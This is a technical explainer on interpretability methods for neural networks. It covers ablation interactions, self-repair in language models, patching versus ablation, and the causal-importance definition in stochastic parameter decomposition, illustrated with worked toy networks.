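The left side is the damage from removing the whole set together. The first sum is the damage from removing each component alone, and the second adds an interaction for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. For D and E, this gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. A positive interaction between two components means that removing either one does more damage once the other is gone, as with redundant parts, while a negative interaction means that it does less, as with parts that depend on each other.

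Some heads in GPT-2 clearly depend on others. One group detects that a name has appeared twice, and another, called S-inhibition heads, uses this information to steer the model away from the repeated name. All 36 pairs of a detecting head and an S-inhibition head have negative interactions, as expected in a chain, because the S-inhibition heads have less information to use when detection fails.

The sign of an interaction therefore distinguishes two cases that Shapley values do not. But a set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms, which is too many to measure, so researchers have to decide in advance which groups to test.

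### The discovery of self-repair

Researchers first noticed redundancy in language models when ablations did less damage than they expected. Wang and colleagues, who published the Mary-and-John circuit in 2023, removed its name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. Other heads then began to push the output towards the right name. They labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers", although only four behaved much like the originals. In the same year, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a whole attention layer from Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, later layers partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

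Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behavior when they removed single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If no later part of the model responded, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which Rushing and Nanda call self-repair.

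Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average across a million tokens. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation.

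They identified two mechanisms. One is the rescaling step before the output, called LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. The change in the correct token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

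where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head lowers the divisor by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, for a net fall of 0.21. A 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the head's effect, though no other component has responded at all.

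Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. How often it contributes depends on the replacement value. In Pythia-160M, on the tokens where one head's direct effect was largest, ablating that head shrank LayerNorm's divisor 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

The other mechanism is a small group of neurons that partly erase what earlier components have written. When a researcher removes an earlier component, these neurons have less to erase, so their erasure weakens. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt.

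### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the compensating parts already respond to a component's signal in the intact network, and ablating the component weakens that signal rather than switching those parts on. A standard ablation can't test this because it measures the response at only one signal strength, where a part that switches on and a part that responds in proportion can look identical.

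They therefore varied the signal gradually, using the matched true and false statements described in the first section. In each of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for 53–57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's values on the two statements of a pair, and let $\Delta$ be its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. They set the neuron to

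$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

and call $\lambda$ the dose. At a dose of +1 the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it has the midpoint value, which favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement.

Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose, $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron takes the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives +2, which exaggerates the correct signal. Zero ablation therefore affects the two prompts differently and doesn't remove the signal from either.

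Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set is balanced, but can be far from neutral on a single pair. The dose reached 5.1 in either direction when a neuron's values on the two statements were close. Resampling from the same task gives a dose of +1 or −1 with roughly equal probability, because the borrowed value comes from a statement of either the same kind or the opposite kind.

To see how a later part of the network responds, they hold the core at some dose and record the verdict margin. They then also give the later part the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose. The drop in the margin is the part's contribution $E_r$ at that dose. Because the core has the same dose in both measurements, its own effect cancels. They propose that within the natural range, from +1 to −1, the contribution follows a straight line:

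$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the part responds to the core. Parts with a positive slope, called relays, contribute more to the correct verdict when the core's signal is stronger. Parts with a negative slope, called counterweights, contribute less.

The Qwen neuron that pushed towards the wrong verdict in the first section is a counterweight, with a slope of −1.16 and a value of about −1.8 at the neutral dose. On this line, its contribution is −2.9 logits in the intact model, −1.8 when the core is neutral and −0.6 when the core has the opposite value. The neuron opposes the correct verdict throughout the natural range, but less strongly as the core's signal weakens. A researcher who ablated only the core would find less damage than expected and might conclude that a backup had compensated.

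They tested 81 later parts, mostly neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. The test checked whether the slope was zero, not whether the response was linear, although 68 is often given as the number of parts that follow the law.

A separate check tested the shape of the response by fitting lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measuring the responses at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model, and typically missed by about 9% of a part's range. A gentle curve did better, cutting the squared error (measured against the uncertainty in the data) by a factor of six. Because the new doses also lay between the fitted ones, the check shows that the response is smooth and that a line describes it fairly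 well, but not that a line is the correct form. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line fails.

This is still evidence against a sharp switch, which would leave a part's contribution flat until the core had lost enough signal and then raise it suddenly. Parts whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it tracks a part's effect in the intact model about as well as it tracks steepness.

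### One cause or several

The dose account explains some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. If a part has a fixed slope but each ablation delivers a different dose, its response will vary from prompt to prompt even though its mechanism doesn't change. The erasing neurons also fit the account, since they counteract an earlier signal and do so less when it weakens. But Ahmad and colleagues leave it to future work to show that the account explains self-repair beyond the tasks they tested. Their main experiment covers one true-or-false task, measured at a single word.

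In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the later parts' contributions, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. The two figures measure different things, and the interventions also differ. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged one natural value for another, which is unlikely to shrink the residual stream much, whereas removing a head's output often does shrink it. Their low figure is therefore weak evidence that rescaling is unimportant in ordinary ablations.

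A straight line is also not enough to show that a part was a counterweight. In the worked network, let D's mask be a number $d$ between 0 and 1. E then contributes $\min(1, d+1) - \min(1, d) = 1 - d$. This is a straight line with a negative slope, yet E contributes nothing when D is intact. E is a backup whose contribution grows gradually as $d$ falls. Its dependence on D is built into the network before the ablation, but it does not oppose D. Showing that a part was already opposing the correct answer requires a measured negative contribution in the intact model, as with the Qwen neuron.

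Two studies of GPT-2 let us compare the dose account with direct evidence of backup. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of two name movers and measured the response of the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. One of the seven is also a name mover, which again shows that a head with a negative slope doesn't necessarily work against the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured several heads' contributions to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. The table combines the two studies' results for the heads that both report, where L10H7 means head 7 of layer 10.

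| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope | Change in contribution after removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | +1.52 (from −1.25 to +0.27) |
| L11H2 | backup | −0.127 | +0.60 (from −0.36 to +0.24) |
| L10H2 | backup | −0.084 | +0.26 (from +0.05 to +0.31) |
| L11H9 | backup | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| L10H10 | backup | −0.018 | no more than 0.02 either way |
| L10H6 | backup | −0.012 (not clearly different from zero) | +0.10 |
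| L10H1 | backup | −0.004 (not clearly different from zero) | no more than 0.02 either way |

The two studies used different replacement prompts, and one intervened on two name movers while the other removed the whole group, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The order of the heads is still very similar. By far the largest change is in L10H7, which normally suppresses the name the model is about to give and stops doing so when the name movers are removed. This supports the claim that much of the apparent repair is a loss of suppression. L10H10 and L10H1, two of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, barely change, so the word "backup" fits them poorly in these experiments.

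L10H6 is harder to interpret because its slope could be zero, yet its contribution grows when the name movers are removed. The difference in methods may explain this, or the head may respond mainly when the whole group is removed. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and become active only under ablation.

The evidence supports a gradual, built-in response as the best explanation of self-repair in most of the components tested. But rescaling is a separate mechanism with its own formula, and the earlier view that self-repair has several causes still seems right.

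### Why patching and ablation disagree

Ablation can also seem to underrate a component even when nothing compensates for its loss. If patching a component's activation from one input (the donor) into another (the receiver) flips the answer, the patched signal is sufficient to change the decision. Ablating the same component may still leave the receiver's answer unchanged.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) explains this with a simple additive model. Several components, called carriers, each add a number to a score, and the network answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose two carriers each contribute +1 on the donor, for a score of 2, and −½ on the receiver, for a score of −1.

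| Intervention on the receiver | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | B |
| patch one carrier from the donor | +½ | A |
| ablate one carrier | −½ | B |
| ablate both carriers | 0 | undecided |

Patching one carrier changes its contribution from −½ to +1, a shift of 1½, which is enough to flip the answer. Ablating it changes the contribution from −½ to 0, a shift of only ½. In general, patching measures the difference between a carrier's values on the two inputs, while ablation measures how far its value on the receiver is from zero, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

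The two interventions disagree because they change the carrier by different amounts. Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy among the carriers, but it remains when one carrier is replaced with a constant −½ on both inputs. The receiver's score is still −1, patching the remaining carrier still gives +½, and ablating it still gives −½. Ablation can also have the larger effect. A component that contributes 3 on every input, as A did in the previous section, has no effect when patched and a large one when set to zero.

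Khemais tested the prediction on small transformers trained to look up the value that belongs to a key. In one format the prompt shows the key itself, and in the other it shows a disguised key that the network must first decode. In one trained network, patching the output of the first layer's multilayer perceptron typically reproduced the donor's result almost exactly (104% of the difference) and flipped the answer on 85% of test pairs. Removing the same signal from the weights still left 57% of answers correct in the receiver's format. The component was therefore sufficient under patching but unnecessary on most inputs, although removing its signal caused errors on the other 43%.

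Removing more components can even reverse the effect, so testing only one removal can lead to the wrong conclusion about another. In another of these networks, removing one head made the network decode the key unnecessarily on 93% of the prompts that showed the key itself. Removing the perceptron in the same layer as well made the network answer these prompts correctly but take disguised keys at face value 98% of the time.

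The additive model assumes that changing one carrier does not affect the others. Across 39 combinations of removed parts, its predictions were less accurate when the measured interaction between the parts was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

In a real transformer, a head's measured effect depends even on the direction of patching. A researcher can insert the head's value from an altered prompt into a run on the normal prompt and record how far the logit difference falls. The researcher can also insert the head's normal value into a run on the altered prompt and record how far the logit difference rises. If the head's effect didn't depend on the rest of the model, the two changes would be equal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction between a component and the rest of the model as the fall minus the rise.

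For L9H9, the strongest name mover, the rise was 2.58 and the fall was 0.29, so the interaction, calculated before rounding, was −2.28. Restoring this head recovers much of the model's performance when the other parts are working from the altered prompt, but replacing it does little damage when they are working normally. It ranks first of 144 heads by the rise and twelfth by the fall. The nine heads that help to detect a repeated name show the reverse pattern. Replacing them does damage, but restoring them to the altered prompt has almost no effect, because that prompt contains no repeated name.

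The interaction has an upper limit:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The first two factors are how far the change of prompt moves the component's output and how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. The third is the maximum curvature of the function $\Psi$ that maps the residual stream to the measured output. The interaction is zero if $\Psi$ is linear over the relevant range, and it must be small if the two prompts produce nearly the same activations.

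Choosing very similar prompts can therefore make the two directions agree, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the altered prompt swaps the two names, the two rankings of GPT-2-small's heads have a correlation of 0.92. When it uses three different names, the correlation falls to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2-medium to 0.15. But the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave similarly in both runs. All four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect repetition, drop out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when the altered prompt uses three different names.

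## Ablatable in any combination: the definition of causal importance

The effect of removing a component depends on which others are removed with it, as A and B and then D and E showed, so anyone listing the parts a network uses on some input has to decide which combinations of removals to consider. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues call a component fully unimportant only if all or any fraction of it could be removed, together with any selection of the other unimportant components, without changing the network's output. They wrote this definition for a method that also chooses what the components are.

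### Splitting weights into subcomponents

Heads and neurons are convenient units, but a network can spread one computation over several heads or use one neuron for several computations. Parameter decomposition instead looks for units in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first method of this kind, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors called parameter components. The components should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Changing those weights would change the output on a text that uses this fact, but setting them to zero should make no difference on any other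 text.

In that first method, each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues made the approach cheaper by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, which a later step can group into larger components. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, but the method can use more subcomponents than that. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a network squeezes three input features into two dimensions with the matrix

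$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that only one feature is present at a time. The matrix has rank 2, so its two rows would do as subcomponents, but the second and third features would then need both. Splitting the matrix into its three columns gives one more subcomponent, and each feature needs only its own column.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on larger versions of this network, with five features in two dimensions and forty in ten. In both cases they knew the right answer in advance, and the method found subcomponents that matched the columns almost perfectly. In the five-feature network they supplied 20 subcomponents, and training shrank the 15 unneeded ones to almost nothing.

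Trained subcomponents rarely add up to the original matrix exactly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a remainder for each matrix:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

The remainder can have any rank, so it could hide a complicated computation. To prevent this, they set its importance to 0 on every input, so the network must work whether the remainder is present, absent or partly removed. They also penalize its size. In their small language model, dropping all the remainders raised the cross-entropy only from 2.71 to 2.72.

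That model's matrices have a combined rank of at most 18,432, less than half the number of subcomponents the team supplied. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) claims that in larger models the method produces subcomponents that people can't make sense of and that work poorly for editing. That criticism is about how the method finds subcomponents, not about the definition of importance, which applies to any way of splitting the weights.

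### The definition

Take an input $x$ and give each subcomponent $c$ a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, its causal importance. (In practice a trained network predicts these numbers.) Bushnaq and colleagues then define a mask for each subcomponent and a new weight matrix built from the masked subcomponents:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \in [0,1]$$

$$W'(r) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top$$

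The importances are valid if the network's output $f$ stays approximately the same whatever the values of $r$:

$$\forall r: \quad f\big(x \mid W'(r)\big) \approx f(x \mid W)$$

The number $r_c$, called the source, sets how much of the permitted ablation is applied. At $r_c = 1$ the mask is 1 and the subcomponent is not ablated, while at $r_c = 0$ the mask equals the importance $g_c$, the lowest value allowed. For example, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.4 and a source of 0.5 gets a mask of 0.7. An importance of 1 fixes the mask at 1, and an importance of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1.

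The definition covers joint removals because every subcomponent has its own source. With two subcomponents, the permitted masks fill a rectangle. One corner is the intact network, and the opposite corner is the network with both subcomponents ablated as far as their importances allow. At each of the other two corners, only one subcomponent is ablated, and the points in between are partial ablations. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, describes the permitted masks for more subcomponents as a box with more dimensions. The output must stay the same for every mask in the box.

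Partial ablations need to be checked separately because they can change a network's output even when full ablation doesn't. Suppose a half-strength signal switches on one later neuron, and a full-strength signal also switches on a second neuron that cancels the first. The output is then the same with the full signal and with none, but different with half, so only a partial ablation reveals that the network responds to the signal.

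If the important subcomponents have an importance of 1 and the rest 0, the definition simplifies to what the 2026 paper calls mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that every set of components that includes the important ones is sufficient to produce the output. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company where several of the authors work, similarly describes a good subcomponent as one that, outside its specific role, can be "removed (or not!)" without hurting performance. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) keeps this rule but looks only for the subcomponents that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less computation.

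No one can test every combination of mask values for a language model. Each subcomponent has a separate mask at every position in the text, so a 512-token text has about 20 million masks in the small model, and each can take any value in its range. The researchers therefore test only a sample of combinations, some random and some chosen to damage the model's output.

The condition limits only how low the importances can go. Giving every subcomponent an importance of 1 always satisfies it, because the box shrinks to a single point, the intact network. (The remainder keeps its importance of 0, but here we can treat the remainder itself as zero.) To get informative numbers, Bushnaq and colleagues also penalize high importances, so a subcomponent's importance is in effect the lowest value the condition allows. There can be more than one set of lowest values, as in the six-component network.

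### Importance in the six-component network

The formula for the worked network also accepts masks between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = 3A - 3B + 2C + \min(1,\, D + E) + 0F$$

Suppose first that the output must stay at exactly 3. Lowering A's mask to $g_A$ and leaving everything else in place gives an output of $3g_A$, so $g_A$ must be 1. The same reasoning gives B and C an importance of 1. F's mask can take any value, so its importance is 0. The worst case for D and E is when both masks are at their lowest values. The output then stays at 3 only if $g_D + g_E$ is at least 1.

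| Component | Effect of removing it alone | Lowest causal importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 |
| B | +3 | 1 |
| C | −2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | any pair of values |
| E | 0 | that sums to 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 |

This removes the coincidences from the previous section. Of the 14 combinations that reproduce the output, only six still do so no matter which other components a researcher restores. The smallest are {A, B, C, D} and {A, B, C, E}.

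The values for D and E are not unique. D can have an importance of 1 and E 0, or the reverse, or each can have 0.5. The penalty on high importances decides between them. It adds up $g^p$ over all the subcomponents, where $p$ is a positive number that the researchers choose. For D and E it gives:

| $p$ | Penalty for (1, 0) | Penalty for (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

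The penalty favours choosing one component and dismissing the other when $p$ is below 1, and an even split when $p$ is above 1. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues lower $p$ steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because large values make training easier while small values come closer to counting the important subcomponents. $p$ drops below 1 after 62.5% of training, and the penalty then favours a different answer for a pair like D and E, although the network they are studying hasn't changed.

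The 2025 paper explains why values of $p$ above 1 don't encourage needless splitting. If training split one important subcomponent into two, the network would still need both pieces, so each would have an importance of about 1 and the penalty would rise. This reasoning holds for C, whose two halves would each contribute 1 and both be needed, but not for D and E, because either of them can supply the whole unit.

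An even split gives D and E a causal importance of 0.5 each, which means that a researcher can halve both at once without changing the output. These numbers equal the Shapley values of D and E but don't measure shares of credit.

If D has an importance of 1 and E has 0, removing D from the intact network still changes nothing, because E takes over. D's importance of 1 means that D has to stay for E to be freely removable. The 2026 paper describes a subcomponent with an importance of 1 as one that can't be ablated without affecting the output, which is false for D here. The 2025 paper is more careful, noting that self-repair can preserve an output when an important subcomponent is missing, so a subcomponent can be causally important even though the output doesn't depend on it in the usual sense.

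Someone who tries to delete a behaviour by removing every subcomponent with an importance of 1 would remove D but leave E, which can do the same job.

### A threshold for keeping, not a measure of effect

The definition asks for approximately the same output, so some error is acceptable. Suppose that the output may move by up to 0.2, and that a single component adds $a$ to it. A mask of $m$ removes $a(1-m)$, so the lowest permitted mask is

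$$g = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{0.2}{|a|}\right)$$

| Contribution | Causal importance |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.998 |

Removing the component that contributes 100 has fifty times the effect of removing the one that contributes 2, but its importance is less than 0.1 higher. Doubling a contribution from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the importance by 0.5. Causal importance is therefore a threshold, the minimum fraction of a component that has to stay. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise take an importance of 0.95 to mean that a subcomponent can be ablated by up to 5%. Researchers still have to measure ablation effects to find out which of two needed components matters more.

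The components also share the permitted error. In the six-component network, the importance of A alone could fall to 0.933, or that of C alone to 0.9, and either cut would lower the output by 0.2. Both cuts together would lower it by 0.4, which is too much. If $p$ is 1, the total penalty is lowest when D and E use the whole allowance for downward errors. Their importances then need to sum to only 0.8, while A and C stay at 1. Cutting D or E reduces the penalty more per unit of error because their contribution is the smallest. B can still fall to 0.933, because cutting B raises the output and so uses the allowance for upward errors. Cuts to A and B can't offset each other, since the permitted combinations include cutting A without B.

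Intermediate values are less common in practice than in these examples. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that their trained predictor sorts subcomponents in a mostly binary way, although real subcomponents affect the output to many different degrees. They suggest improving this by predicting a cut-off for each subcomponent, so a researcher could choose between a short, rough account of a computation and a longer, more accurate one.

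### Active subcomponents that don't matter

Importance is separate from subcomponent activation, which the 2026 paper defines as

$$a_c = \lVert U_c \rVert \, V_c^\top x$$

where $x$ is now the vector that reaches the weight matrix. This is the inner activation from the earlier section, multiplied by the length of $U_c$. The extra factor is there because doubling $U_c$ and halving $V_c$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged but halves the inner activation. With the factor included, the result is the same either way.

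To illustrate the difference, suppose that the three-feature network has a second matrix, the transpose of $W$, which turns the two hidden numbers back into three outputs, and that a function called ReLU then replaces negative numbers with 0. If the first feature is present, the hidden vector is (1, 0) and the second matrix produces 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into the correct outputs, 1, 0 and 0. The subcomponent that writes the second output has an activation of −0.5. Any mask between 0 and 1 leaves its contribution between −0.5 and 0, which ReLU turns into 0, so the subcomponent has an importance of 0 even though it is active.

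*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives another example, in which a subcomponent of an attention head's query matrix writes a signal that no key matches. But zero activation usually does mean zero importance, except when other permitted ablations change the vector that reaches the subcomponent and make it active.

### Why every combination has to work

A simpler test would remove all the unimportant components together and check the output once. Braun and colleagues' method did roughly this, running the network with only a fixed number of top-ranked components and training it to match the original output. The argument for a stricter test is that if a component is unimportant on some input, meaning the network doesn't use it, the output shouldn't depend on whether the component is there, missing or partly there.

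Under the stricter rule, A and B in the worked network are both important, because removing either one alone changes the output. A weaker rule would only require an explanation to include enough components to reproduce the output. C and D meet that standard, because the other four components can all be removed at once. But an explanation with only C and D doesn't describe how the network produces its output, because it leaves out the two largest contributions, 3 from A and −3 from B, which happen to cancel.

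The simpler test has a more serious problem when training sets both the components and their importances. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that would pass the test perfectly and explain nothing. It has one component for each training input, which produces the right output for that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the sum equal the original weights. The result is a lookup table that needs only one component per input and can be built without looking inside the network.

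A network with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is $2x_1 + x_2$, so its weights are (2, 1). The training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 2), with outputs 3 and 4. The invented components are P = (3, 0) for the first input and Q = (0, 2) for the second, plus a filler R = (−1, −1) that makes the three sum to (2, 1). On the first input, only P is supposed to matter.

| Components in place on input (1, 1) | Weights | Output |
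|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0) | 3 |
| P, half of Q, half of R | (2.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| P, Q, R | (2, 1) | 3 |
| P, Q | (3, 2) | 5 |
| P, R | (2, −1) | 1 |

The lookup table passes the simpler test in the first row. It also passes when Q and R are scaled down by the same fraction, so partial ablations don't detect the problem unless Q and R can have different masks. It fails in the last two rows, because Q and R are supposed to be irrelevant on this input but change the output when either is present without the other. The invented components also fail on new inputs. For (2, 1) the correct output is 5, but P gives 6 and Q gives 2.

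*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives a subtler example that training might find. Suppose the three-feature network has an extra layer between its two matrices that passes the two hidden numbers on unchanged. This layer is the 2×2 identity matrix, which has rank 2, so a genuine decomposition needs two subcomponents, and most inputs use both. A fake decomposition has one subcomponent for each of the three directions the hidden vector can take, plus filler that makes the subcomponents sum to the identity matrix. When the first feature is present, its subcomponent alone correctly passes on the vector (1, 0). The fake decomposition therefore needs only one subcomponent per input and gets a lower penalty than the genuine one.

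The fake works only if the predictor of causal importance picks the right subcomponent for each input, in which case the predictor would be doing part of the network's computation. Varying the masks independently prevents this. If the second direction's subcomponent is also switched on when the first feature is present, the layer outputs (1.25, −0.43) instead of (1, 0).

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this case in the 2025 paper by adding an identity matrix to the toy networks with five and forty features. Their method split the matrix into the correct number of subcomponents, two and ten respectively, and almost all of them were important on every input. They report that the earlier method failed on these networks. This supports the stricter rule, but the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the earlier method also estimated importance from gradients and needed the number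 of active components in advance.

The last step of the argument concerns combining explanations. Suppose that the set $S_1$ contains the important components for input $x_1$, and $S_2$ contains those for $x_2$. A researcher who wants to understand both inputs will naturally put the two sets together. If $\theta_i$ is the weight vector of component $i$, then the 2026 paper points out that

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big)$$

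and likewise for $x_2$. This follows directly from the definition, because the combined set is $S_1$ plus some components that are unimportant for $x_1$, and any selection of those may be present. The approximation doesn't get worse as a researcher adds more inputs, since every combined set is already one of the permitted combinations.

Explanations that pass only the simpler test can't be combined in this way. If C and D explain the worked network's output on one input, and A is needed on another, the combined set is A, C and D, which gives 6 instead of 3 on the first input. Under the stricter rule, the explanation for the first input is A, B, C and D, and adding components needed for other inputs doesn't change the output on the first.

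Model editing also relies on being able to ablate unimportant subcomponents in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing a model's knowledge of biology by masking subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. Those subcomponents are unimportant in other contexts, so the model should behave as before there.

Together these points make a good case for testing many combinations, but not quite for testing all of them. Combining explanations involves only whole components, and only sets of components important on some inputs. Most points in the box don't correspond to any explanation or edit that anyone would use. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how strict the requirement has to be for explanations to combine properly. Someone who wants only a short account of a single output has less reason to accept the stricter rule, although the problem of A and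 B remains.

### What the definition leaves to the researcher

A component's importance depends on the permitted error, and nothing in the network determines what that error should be. A component that contributes 0.2 to the output has an importance of 0 if the output may move by 0.2, but 0.9 if it may move by only 0.02. Small contributions also add up. Suppose that 1,000 components each contribute 0.001 and that the output may move by 0.2. Any one of them can be ablated, but ablating all of them would move the output by 1. Only 200 can have an importance of 0, and if the other 800 have to stay whole, they get an importance of 1 although they are no different from the 200.

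In training, researchers control the permitted error indirectly, by choosing how heavily to weigh the penalty on importances against the reconstruction loss. The 2025 paper notes that, in an ideal case where unused mechanisms have exactly no effect and training has no noise, any weight slightly above zero should be enough to make the right decomposition the best one. But in its experiments with a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, too low a weight left many subcomponents important on a single input, while too high a weight pushed importances that should have been 1 far below it and raised the reconstruction loss. High weights also split one matrix into too many subcomponents, which later turned out to come largely from a technical mistake that let masks become negative.

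The choice between redundant components is also arbitrary, and a second penalty in the 2026 paper could make it inconsistent. To encourage specialized subcomponents, this penalty is disproportionately higher for those that are important often. If D and E are interchangeable on two inputs, the penalty is 3.17 for using D both times and 2 for using each once. A perfect optimizer would therefore label D important on one input and E on the other, although the network treats the two inputs alike. It isn't known how often trained predictors do this.

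Some redundancy disappears when training forms the subcomponents. If D and E are in the same matrix, read the same direction and write the same direction, their sum is a rank-one matrix, so one subcomponent can represent both. Its importance would be 0.5, because half of it already supplies the whole unit. Copies in different matrices can't merge this way. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists a network that combines the results of many redundant modules as an open question for the method.

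A different problem arises when two subcomponents have an importance of 1 on every input. Their masks never change, so the definition can't distinguish them from any other pair with the same sum. This is harmless for the identity matrix, where only the sum matters, but two separate mechanisms that a network uses on every input would be just as hard to tell apart. In a discussion of the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the method would have trouble with many circuits in one layer that are all used at every position of every text. They expect the task to be much more manageable when the circuits aren't almost always in use, unless they are always used together.

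Importance also depends on how the researcher groups the subcomponents. Suppose A and B are two parts of one mechanism, and a single mask $m$ now controls both. Their joint contribution is $3m - 3m$, which is 0 for every $m$, so the combined component has an importance of 0, whereas A and B each had an importance of 1 as separate components.

Bushnaq and colleagues recognize that their rule is stricter than necessary, because their method trains rank-one subcomponents first and groups them only afterwards. During training, the output therefore has to survive ablations that split a group apart. If two subcomponents have separate masks, the output has to survive every combination of their two mask values. If they were a single component with one mask, it would have to survive only the combinations where the two values are equal. Some subcomponents may therefore count as important only because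 they are ablated separately from their partners during training. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice. They suggest that future methods could form the groups during training and use them to decide which masks to vary together.

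## Average-case and worst-case removal

Researchers can test causal importances on only a sample of the permitted masks, and the result depends on how they choose the sample. Stochastic ablation draws the masks at random and measures the average damage. Adversarial ablation uses an optimizer to look for the masks that do the most damage.

Average-case and worst-case removal can give very different errors for the same importances. Suppose a predictor wrongly gives A and B in the six-component network an importance of 0, so that their masks $a$ and $b$ can take any value from 0 to 1. With C, D and E in place, the output is $3 + 3(a-b)$ and the squared error is $9(a-b)^2$.

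| Choice of masks | $a$ | $b$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components fully removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 on average |
| Worst | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Removing both components together doesn't reveal the mistake, but random masks do. The average error over random masks is a sixth of the worst error, and only about one mask in 300 gives an error above 8. The gap grows with the number of mistakes. Ten such pairs would give an average error of 15 and a worst error of 900, because the errors partly cancel under random masks but all have the same sign under the worst ones.

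Work outside parameter decomposition also suggests that a single fixed ablation is a lenient test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) considers causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's value with others that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether performance is maintained. In early results, one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was already much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

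### Training with random masks

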